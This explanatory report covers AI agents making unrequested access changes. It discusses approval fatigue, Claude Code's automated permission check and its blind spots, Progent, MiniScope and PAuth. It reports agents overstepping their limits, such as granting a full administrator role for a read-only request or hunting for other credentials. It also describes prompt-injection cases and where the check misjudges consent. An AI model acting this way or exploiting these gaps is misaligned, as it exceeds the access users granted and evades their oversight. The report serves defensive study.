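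*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had approved everything in advance, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. A user might likewise approve a long command without realizing that it makes a program the administrator of a company's cloud account, access they would never knowingly grant.

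Attention also seems to fall with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise.

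Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, because people who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code had improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether it did.

Experienced users may also be moving from approving actions to watching them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching works for a long job that starts to go wrong, but it does little for an access change, which takes one command and finishes before anyone can interrupt.

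### Standing permissions

Users can also stop some of the prompts. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the user can approve it and choose not to be asked again for any command that starts that way. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that the program saves this choice permanently for the project. Approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code in a terminal had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often have run unreviewed.

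Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, which cover general shell access and tools that can run any program, because they would let commands skip the check entirely. Narrower rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that one of them can still let a destructive variation of a command through unreviewed. A rule that allows every command of a cloud provider's access-management tool also stays in force, so it would probably let an agent create a new administrator without review. Users can close this gap with a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the check, though this slows the agent somewhat.

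In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people write better rules when someone explains the choices plainly. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the user's requests. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money and reading private information.

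People in that group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. The share of unrequested actions they then blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who had answered a prompt for every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, users had approved 133 when asked. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people approved a larger share of the remaining prompts. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the size of the difference is less certain than it would be in a fully randomised study.

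### What the automated check reads

The agent can read files and edit most of those in the project folder without going through the automated check, because programmers can inspect and reverse edits there. Shell commands, web requests and actions in connected services generally go through the check unless a standing permission already covers them.

The check receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, the proposed action and most of the agent's earlier actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes command results and web page contents, where an attacker might have planted instructions. The agent still reads that material, so a separate scan looks there for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds any.

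This makes the check harder to manipulate but gives it less information. Suppose an agent lists the jobs running on a shared computer and then cancels one by its number. The list may have shown that the job belonged to a colleague, but the check receives only the number.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step, and may clear it. In March, Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40.

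When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without evading the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Letting the agent try another way keeps long jobs running, but the agent may misjudge what the block was meant to prevent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that trying another way can feel like overreach when the user objected to the action's purpose, not just its method.

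### Rules on credentials and access

Several of the default rules concern changes to access. The check should block the agent from searching credential stores for usable tokens, changing its own permission settings, or installing an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to a computer remotely without a password. The current list in Anthropic's documentation also includes granting permissions in a cloud account or code repository, writing to a store of secrets, and printing a working credential into a file or the session's transcript.

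Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens, much like the start of the PocketOS incident. The company lists this as behaviour the check blocks, because the tokens might belong to a different task. But the agent's built-in tools for reading and searching files don't go through the check, and the current version omits those lookups from the record the check receives. If an agent found a token that way, the check could intervene only when the agent tried to use it.

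Even with this check running, the credential rules might not stop an agent from misusing a token it finds. By default, the agent may read a project's credentials file and send each credential to the service it belongs to. The PocketOS agent, for example, sent a Railway token to Railway. If the check had been running there, the rule against deleting things the agent didn't create would have been more likely to save the database. If an agent used a found token to change access, the rule against granting permissions would have to stop it.

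### The request for read-only billing access

Anthropic reports that the check stopped one access change inside the company. Someone asked Claude to grant read-only access to billing information, but Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The check caught the mismatch before the grant took effect.

Like making Ana an editor of the household budget, granting the administrator role would have met the request but given far more access than it needed. Whoever received the role could have read the bills, but could also have changed other people's permissions or deleted data. Anthropic doesn't explain Claude's choice, but an agent trying to finish a task has an obvious reason to choose an administrator role, because it will work whichever billing permission turns out to be necessary.

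The case suits this kind of check because the request included the words "read-only" and the proposed action included the role. A harder case would be one where the agent adds the person to a group called "finance-tools" whose permissions are listed elsewhere. The check might miss that the group's members are administrators, because the name looks harmless and the check's input excludes the results of earlier commands. Anthropic chose the case to illustrate a success and gives no count of over-broad grants that the check allowed.

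### The study of 1,053 testers

Some of Anthropic's evidence comes from a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because the vendor had changed only the text. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Anthropic then ran the automated check on the same commands.

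| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Having a person review every command as well would have reduced the number missed only from 116 to 110, so with reviewers this inattentive, keeping the old prompt alongside the check would have gained almost nothing. Anthropic published how many commands people and the check each blocked in total and how many each blocked alone. The 137 blocked by both and the 110 missed by both follow by subtraction.

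Testers also got worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's block rate stayed flat. This decline fits the idea of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on.

The testers were not using their own accounts, so they had little to lose. People might examine a command more carefully if it could give a stranger control of their employer's systems. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic designed the check and paid for the study, and it benefits commercially when the agent can run longer without stopping. A study of dangerous commands also can't show how often the check blocks safe ones, since a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

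Yan's results suggest that people can do much better under other conditions. Participants who answered a prompt for each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language that named the data, recipient or amount, and they had just answered questions about similar actions. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the 13.6% figure probably reflects how people perform when reading code in a long stream of prompts more than how well they judge access changes in general.

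Asking the user the right questions isn't enough either. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight routine actions itself and passed ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Users blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation in which each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one. In the simulation, fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are important. The fatigue rates are assumptions, but the conclusion is sensible for access changes, which are rare and often serious.

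### Errors in real work

The dangerous commands in the testers' study were meant to be obvious. Anthropic's March test used 52 overeager actions from its employees' real sessions, and these actions are harder to judge. The check missed about nine of them, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The 17% figure looks optimistic for two reasons. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 cases when it tuned the first stage. However, the March version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the current default is the newer Sonnet 5, which may do better.

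The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions. The slower second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had caught. Even a low false-alarm rate per action adds up over a session. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at Gusto, a software company where about 10% of sessions included at least one block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

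Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

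These sessions were not randomly assigned to auto or manual mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. If other users do the same, manual sessions include more work where mistakes are serious, and they would show more serious harm even if manual approval were safer. Both percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so neither estimates the risk in ordinary use.

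Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the safeguards off, so this test shows little about what the check adds.

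In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode's check is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package with instructions for the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and sends out the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. The command looks like an ordinary part of the task, and the harmful code is in a program that the check hasn't examined.

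### Why the check mistakes a general request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The check treated the request as consent because it concerned the same pull request, although the user had never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the check treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the new one.

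The mistake is easy to make because judging consent requires different evidence from judging danger. A command usually shows that it deletes something or grants a role, but consent depends on what the user meant. People describe the result they want without listing the steps they would refuse, so the conversation contains a sentence that resembles approval and nothing that resembles an objection. The second stage probably makes the mistake more likely, since its purpose is to find good reasons to release actions that the first stage stopped.

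General requests also authorise many actions that the user doesn't name. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder expects it to move files without asking about each one. A check that accepted only named actions would block much of the work people want done. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code's automated check on tasks that deliberately left the limits of a request unclear. In one task, a user asks for old experiment files to be deleted but doesn't say whose, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. On these tasks, the check barely distinguished actions within the permitted scope from actions beyond it. It blocked 19 of the 52 actions within the scope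 and approved 13 of the 24 beyond it.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. When they reran the check on the same 24 actions, it missed 16 with the original requests and 2 with the added sentence. (The 16 differs from the earlier 13 because the check's results vary between runs.) Wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with this sentence, Claude Code and two other coding agents never proposed an action outside the stated scope.

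*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar result. Claude Code never overstepped when given the original prompts, which stated what the user had authorised. When the researchers removed that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios.

Most of the failures in these ambiguous tasks seem to come from missing information more than poor reasoning. Across the three products, Yang and colleagues counted 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and 132 of them broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier result. A careful person with the same information would have missed many of those too. Using stronger models from the same vendors didn't reduce misses in the two products other than Claude Code. In Claude Code, the stronger model declined to judge the flagged actions, which the program counts as blocking them.

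The results with added sentences are a best case, because the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key and an ordinary user would forget something. The tasks involved deleting files, cancelling jobs and restarting services, not changing who can log in, but requests about access are often ambiguous in the same way. For example, "Give Priya what she needs for the audit" doesn't specify whether she should only see invoices or also be able to edit them, and the user may be the only one who knows.

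That is a good reason to ask, but Anthropic says auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The company's written standard for consent is stricter. The user's message must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite, and the approval normally covers only that action. In Priya's case, the message would have to name the role and the account. But a model still has to apply the standard, and the March version made its mistakes even though it had already been instructed not to read vague requests as consent.

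### From typed commands to settings pages

Anthropic's figures are for Claude Code, where an access change usually appears as text. A command to share a file or grant a role normally includes the person's name and the level of access. An action in a connected service can be just as explicit.

Some agents request clicks on a settings page only as coordinates on a screenshot. If a check received only the user's messages and the proposed action, the coordinates wouldn't show that the menu entry at that position reads "Editor". To judge the click, the check would also need the screenshot or the text of the page. Claude Code's check leaves out that kind of material because an attacker may have written it. Anthropic could supply trusted labels for the buttons instead. Its published tests don't show how well the check judges changes on settings pages.

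It makes sense to keep a person involved in access changes even where the automated check performs better on average, because the user often has information about the intended scope that isn't available to the check, and the prompts would be few. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A user could also set it not to approve new roles, keys and sharing settings.

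Claude Code's "ask" rules force a prompt even in auto mode, but only for commands that match their wording. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with `git push` misses the same command when the agent inserts an option after `git`. A user can also type "don't change anyone's permissions" into the conversation, and the automated check will treat that as a reason to block. But in a long session, the program shortens the earlier conversation to save space and may drop the instruction. For a guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a fixed rule that denies the action before the check runs.

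## Two designs that limit an agent's access in advance

If a rule blocks an action in advance, nobody has to judge that action at the time, but somebody still has to decide what the agent may do. The usual guide is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. An agent that can't reach a file's sharing settings can't change them, whatever it has read or misunderstood. Noyan makes the same point about credentials in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, writing that one the agent doesn't hold "cannot be misused regardless of the agent's reasoning".

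The principle is easiest to apply to a program that does the same job every time. A backup program reads files and writes copies, so its author can list what it needs. An agent's needs depend on the task, and often nobody knows them until the agent has begun. If a parent asks an agent to "deal with the emails from school", it might need the calendar, a payment page or neither. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that a fixed set of permissions that covers every task will exceed what most tasks require. According to Noyan, companies typically grant the large set anyway.

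Agents don't reliably choose the option that gives them less access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents picked a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. Software outside the model therefore has to set the limit. Two designs from 2025, Progent and MiniScope, do this for agents that work through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, such as "send email" with a recipient and a message, that another program carries out.

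### How Progent checks each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls an agent with a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a particular tool and can set conditions on the details of the call. For example, a rule might allow chat messages only when the recipient is "alice".

When the agent makes a call, Progent looks first for a matching "forbid" rule and then for a matching "allow" rule. If it finds neither, it blocks the call. This step uses no language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. When Progent blocks a call, the agent receives an error message with the reason and can continue with the rest of its task.

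Few people would write a new policy for every request, so a language model drafts one before the agent has read anything from outside. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The tasks are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs three more tools, but once it has looked up the user's Slack name, it needs to write to only one recipient. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

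The language model proposes a new policy when the agent learns something relevant, and Progent compares it with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. An SMT solver, a program that tests logical statements, checks this for every possible combination of details. Limiting Slack messages to one recipient passes. Adding the three tools fails, as does permission to email the stranger, so both of those updates need approval.

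Replacing one permitted recipient with another also counts as an expansion, even though the number of recipients stays the same. This rule suits access changes such as replacing a recovery address.

The user or developer chooses whether a person reviews expansions or the software accepts them all, refuses them all, or follows a separate rule for each tool. Users and employers can also write permanent rules that take priority over the policy for a task. A permanent ban on tools that change passwords or recovery settings would hold even if the language model drafted a policy that allowed them.

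### Progent's results and the first policy

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0%, and the agent still completed its legitimate tasks about as often. On a second set of tests, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed.

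Those results come from a setting in which Progent accepted every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. But this reviewer was idealised, never giving unrestricted access to sensitive tools and always rejecting malicious addresses. The testers in Anthropic's study, by contrast, let most dangerous commands through. Progent at least rarely needs a person's approval, since only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

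Most of the protection came from the first policy. When the researchers kept it fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. This result somewhat supports *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes predicting all of a task's permissions from its description, because a compromised agent can't influence a decision made before it starts. But with a fixed policy, the agent in the email example would have had to stop after finding the email.

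*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text could lead Progent to loosen its own limits. That can happen if the user has chosen to accept changes automatically. Otherwise, the solver detects that a change would loosen the limits, and the attacker has to get it past a person or a rule. The paper also objects that the guarantee depends on a correct policy, and this objection is harder to answer.

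The guarantee applies only once the first policy is in place. If a user asks an agent to "give Priya what she needs for the audit", the model that drafts the policy has no more information about Priya's job than the agent has. It might allow an administrator role she doesn't need, and Progent would then enforce that policy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests can produce policies that are too broad. Their tests used planted instructions, so the low attack rates don't show how well Progent limits an agent that oversteps without being attacked. For access changes, it would be worth having the user approve the first policy too.

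### How MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) sets an agent's limits using the OAuth scopes that services already publish, rather than a language model. A service's documentation lists which scopes authorise each method, a single operation such as creating an event. MiniScope uses this to list all the methods each scope allows. If one scope's methods all appear in another's list, MiniScope places the first scope beneath the second. Google Calendar's 17 scopes and 37 methods form a single tree, with full calendar access at the top.

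The agent submits a plan of the calls it expects to make, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. By default, a scope's cost is the number of methods it allows. If xᵥ is 1 when MiniScope requests scope v and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is to

minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ,

on the condition that at least one requested scope covers each planned call.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give an agent more scopes than it needs. Suppose one call works with either scope A, which allows five methods, or scope B, which allows eight, while another call works only with B. Choosing call by call gives the agent both A and B, although B alone is enough. Such overlaps are common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 methods accept scopes from more than one branch of the scope tree.

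MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. The user can refuse, or allow it once, for the session, or always. The agent receives a session token, never the user's real credentials. MiniScope attaches those to a call only after checking that the user's permissions cover it.

In one example, a user asks for a reply to an email about a film night. The email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. Reading the email required only read access, but the agent's new plan includes a deletion, so the user sees a request for full access to Gmail. This warning is useful only if the user realises that a reply shouldn't need full access. If the user refuses, MiniScope aborts the task without sending the reply.

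### What MiniScope costs

MiniScope adds little computing time. In tasks that used several apps, it increased the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, not counting the time users spend on prompts. Having GPT-5 choose the scopes instead took 20.50 seconds in total and cost about six cents more per request. Language models were also worse at choosing scopes. Commercial models found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%.

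Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate how many prompts users would see. Between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At those rates, someone who makes five requests a day would see roughly one to three prompts a day. One simulated user saw about a quarter as many prompts as they would have under a system that asked about each method separately. No real people took part, so the simulation can't show whether anyone would read the prompts.

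A user who chooses "Always allow" every time soon stops seeing prompts, but the agent keeps every permission it has needed. MiniScope treats those permissions as already granted when it plans the next task. After a few months, an agent asked to read one email might be able to delete the whole mailbox.

The solver can also audit existing products. Zhu and colleagues applied it to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector was advertised as read-only but requested access to 12 methods, including editing and deleting events, when five would have been enough. Claude's calendar connector requested nothing extra. Both companies may have changed their connectors since 2025.

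MiniScope measures a scope's power by counting the methods it allows, which is crude. Google has one scope for events on calendars the user owns and another for events on all the user's calendars. MiniScope ranks the first as broader because it allows more methods, although it covers fewer calendars. The solver would therefore tend to choose the second, which also lets the agent edit a colleague's shared calendar.

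*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises a related problem. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-cost solution is unique. If two sets of scopes have the same cost, one might let the agent change who can see the data while the other doesn't. Developers can change the cost model, so a sensible fix would be to assign a very high cost to any method that alters access.

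### Adding a meeting to a calendar

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a budget meeting in Google Calendar for Thursday at three and invite Ana. The agent needs permission to create one event with one guest, and perhaps to check whether the user is free. The table compares full calendar access, the narrower events scope that MiniScope would probably request, and a Progent rule that allows a new event only at that time and with only Ana's address in the guest list.

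| Action | Full calendar scope | Events scope | Progent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the meeting and invite Ana | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Edit or delete other events | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Add a stranger to an existing meeting | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Change who can see or edit the calendar | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delete the whole calendar | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
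| Change the Google password or recovery email | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The events scope prevents an agent from sharing the whole calendar, which is the most obvious access change. It still allows smaller changes, because each event has its own guest list, which determines who receives the description and video link. An agent with this scope could add an outsider to next week's salary review. Preventing that requires a rule about the details of the tool call, as in Progent.

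If Ana replies that her colleague Ben should come too, Progent would treat a second guest as an expansion and could ask the user. MiniScope would let the agent invite him without asking the user, since the scope already covers it. That is convenient in Ben's case, but the agent could invite a stranger the same way.

The two designs work well together because a narrow token limits the harm if the Progent policy is too loose, and Progent can enforce detailed restrictions that the service's scopes can't express. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that designers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Neither design has results from real users on those measures.

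### PAuth and checks by the service

A 2026 design called PAuth moves the check from the agent's side to the service. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that narrower scopes can't solve the problem, because a scope authorises a type of action, not a particular one. A bank can ask a user to let an agent make transfers, but it never learns that the user wanted to send $100 to Bob.

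Under PAuth, each service receives the user's request and derives a formula for the calls it should expect. If the user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a payment to Citi equal to the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter the figure. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but not $101. The user is asked about any call that doesn't fit the formula.

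In tests with five groups of simulated services, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that the researchers had altered, for instance by changing an amount or a recipient. These figures aren't directly comparable with Progent's, because the attacks in Progent's tests first had to fool an agent. Unlike both earlier designs, PAuth can check a value that depends on another service's answer without asking the user to approve each step.

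For the household budget, the only expected change in Google Drive would be adding Ana to that file as a viewer. The agent could make that change without a prompt, but trying to make her an editor would trigger one.

Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's request is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully, so their design does not solve the problem of the audit request for Priya. Every service would also have to adopt PAuth and use a language model to translate requests. Each service would see the user's whole request, so a bank might learn what someone is buying as well as the price.

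### Broad scopes and logged-in browsers

MiniScope can choose only from the scopes a service offers. Railway, for example, had no token limited to managing domains, so even the smallest sufficient permission would have been very powerful. Some apps also request scopes they don't need. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites research that found this in 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks that developers use to build agents and found that they limit which tools an agent can see but, by default, don't check its authority again for each call. An agent allowed to use a sharing tool for one file can therefore use it for any file the underlying credential covers.

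Neither Progent nor MiniScope yet works for an agent that clicks through a website in the user's browser. If such an agent opens Google Calendar in a logged-in browser to add the meeting, it can reach all the actions in the table, including the password page, although Google may ask for further proof of identity before a sensitive change.

Shi and colleagues suggest that a future version could restrict clicks to certain regions of the screen. That could keep an agent inside one application, but it would be an unreliable way to control sharing permissions when "Viewer" and "Editor" are a few pixels apart. Zhu and colleagues believe that MiniScope could cover browser agents if someone defined a suitable permission hierarchy for them. Until then, a user can reduce the risk with a separate browser profile that is logged in only to the sites the task requires, though the agent still has the user's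 full access within each of those sites.

### The banks' warnings in October 2026

Giving an agent a password has much the same effect as giving it a logged-in browser. In October 2026 Bank of America asked customers by email not to share usernames or passwords with AI agents. The bank warned that customers who do so are "responsible for activity resulting from that access" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). The warning doesn't override federal protections against unauthorised transfers, but it leaves room for dispute over whether a transfer was unauthorised when the customer gave the agent the password and never asked for the payment.

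Days earlier, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) had reported in Axios that agents the banks hadn't vetted were accessing customers' accounts. Keverenge writes that some had gone beyond their users' instructions, that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking such agents, and that JPMorganChase and Citi were restricting them. Mills told CBS News, for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases customers had given an agent their login details, against the bank's terms.

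The evidence that agents exceeded their instructions is weak. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the detections. Banks also struggle to tell whether an agent is following instructions. A bank has its own reason to discourage password sharing, since a warning against it may help the bank in a dispute over losses.

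An agent that helps with a budget needs to read transactions, but a bank password can also give it access to the page for changing the phone number that receives security codes. Keverenge mentions read-only connections, which some banks authorise, as an alternative. If a bank blocks agents without offering such a connection, its customers can either copy out their transactions by hand or look for a way around the block.

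### Separate agent accounts and delegated tokens

Instead of sharing a password, a user can give the agent its own account. For the meeting with Ana, the user could share one calendar with that account and let it edit events but not manage sharing. Because the agent never logs in as the user, it can't reach the user's password, recovery settings or other files. The service's records show which account made each change, and the user can end the agent's access by removing its account from the sharing list.

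Giving an agent a separate account works well for calendars and documents, which people already share, but less well for a bank account or a health tracker with a single login. The agent's account also needs its own password and recovery settings, which a person should control. A separate account doesn't improve the agent's judgement about what it can reach. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had their own email accounts and still gave information to people who weren't their owners.

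A delegated token is often more practical when an agent needs access for only one task. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes several extensions to OAuth that make such tokens more precise. One ties a token to a particular service, so other services won't accept it. Another, token exchange, lets the token record that an agent is acting for a certain user. A third, Rich Authorization Requests, can attach details such as a payment amount. Sharma and colleagues object that this last extension would still need a new authorisation for each call, which brings back the stream of prompts.

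*Improving Google A2A Protocol*, a paper on a standard for communication between agents, describes a proposal for credentials that identify the agent itself and define what its user has delegated to it. A service could then apply stricter rules to agents than to people, for example by not letting agents change any account recovery settings.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a leak, because an expired token is useless to whoever finds it. They do much less against an unrequested access change, because an agent with a five-minute token can create a forwarding rule that keeps sending out mail for years.

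An agent can also use a narrow token to obtain a stronger credential. If the token lets the agent create API keys, a new key may grant more access than the token did and remain valid after the token expires. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* proposes a separate check whenever a permitted action gives the agent a new resource or identity. A simpler precaution is to leave key creation out of the token's scope unless the user has asked for a key.

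### Why organisations grant access first

Companies often postpone these limits. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said their organisation now lets AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval.

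Most respondents also agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, the least common choice. Respondents may also overestimate how well they can check an agent's actions afterwards. While 84% claimed to see how their AI systems access data, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes, so the rest might not notice if an agent changed access without being asked.

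Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". His company benefits when customers worry about this, but the explanation is plausible because removing a permission may break something that works, and nobody is sure which permissions the agent still uses.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that an agent begin with minimal scopes and request more when a task needs them, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. Each refusal then shows the owner which permission is missing, whereas an agent with too much access may work for months before anyone has a reason to check its permissions.

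## An experiment on unrequested changes after harmless instructions

Anyone writing a policy for an agent has to guess which ordinary requests might lead it to change access. Jones and colleagues automated this guessing with AutoElicit, a program that takes a harmless instruction, alters the wording slightly, records what a computer-use agent does with it, and tries again until the agent causes harm or the attempts run out. In these tests, the user wants something reasonable, and nobody has planted text for the agent to find. The study appeared in February 2026 and later at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

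### What the researchers looked for

The study defines an unintended behaviour as an unsafe action that departs from what the user wanted, when neither the instruction nor the environment is hostile. An action is unsafe if it exposes private data, corrupts something, or makes data or a system unavailable. The agent must also have acted deliberately, which the researchers check in its written reasoning where that exists. OpenAI's Operator doesn't produce any written reasoning.

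The study therefore leaves out misclicks, although these can also change access. It includes deleted files and background programs that run indefinitely, which have nothing to do with access.

To guide the search, the researchers wrote a catalogue of 28 kinds of state change, 13 in the operating system and 15 in applications. Five of them relate most directly to access.

| Entry in the catalogue | What it covers | Nearest kind of access change |
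|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Letting the wrong people read, change or run a file, or shutting out the right ones | Sharing |
| Application security | Weakening or switching off a program's security features | Authentication |
| Account or session state | Changing whether the user is logged in, public account settings or stored credentials | Authentication |
| Publishing private content | Making a private document or code repository visible to more people | Sharing |
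| Persistence | Adding a scheduled task or startup entry that keeps running unauthorised code | Delegated access |

The catalogue has no separate entry for recovery settings. Any harm counted as a success, whether or not the catalogue listed it, so the study has no success rate for each entry.

The tests ran on an Ubuntu desktop with programs such as a file manager, a spreadsheet and an email client. The researchers dropped multi-program tasks that needed unrestricted use of the Chrome browser. The study is therefore much better evidence about file permissions and system settings than about the security page of an online account.

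### How the search works

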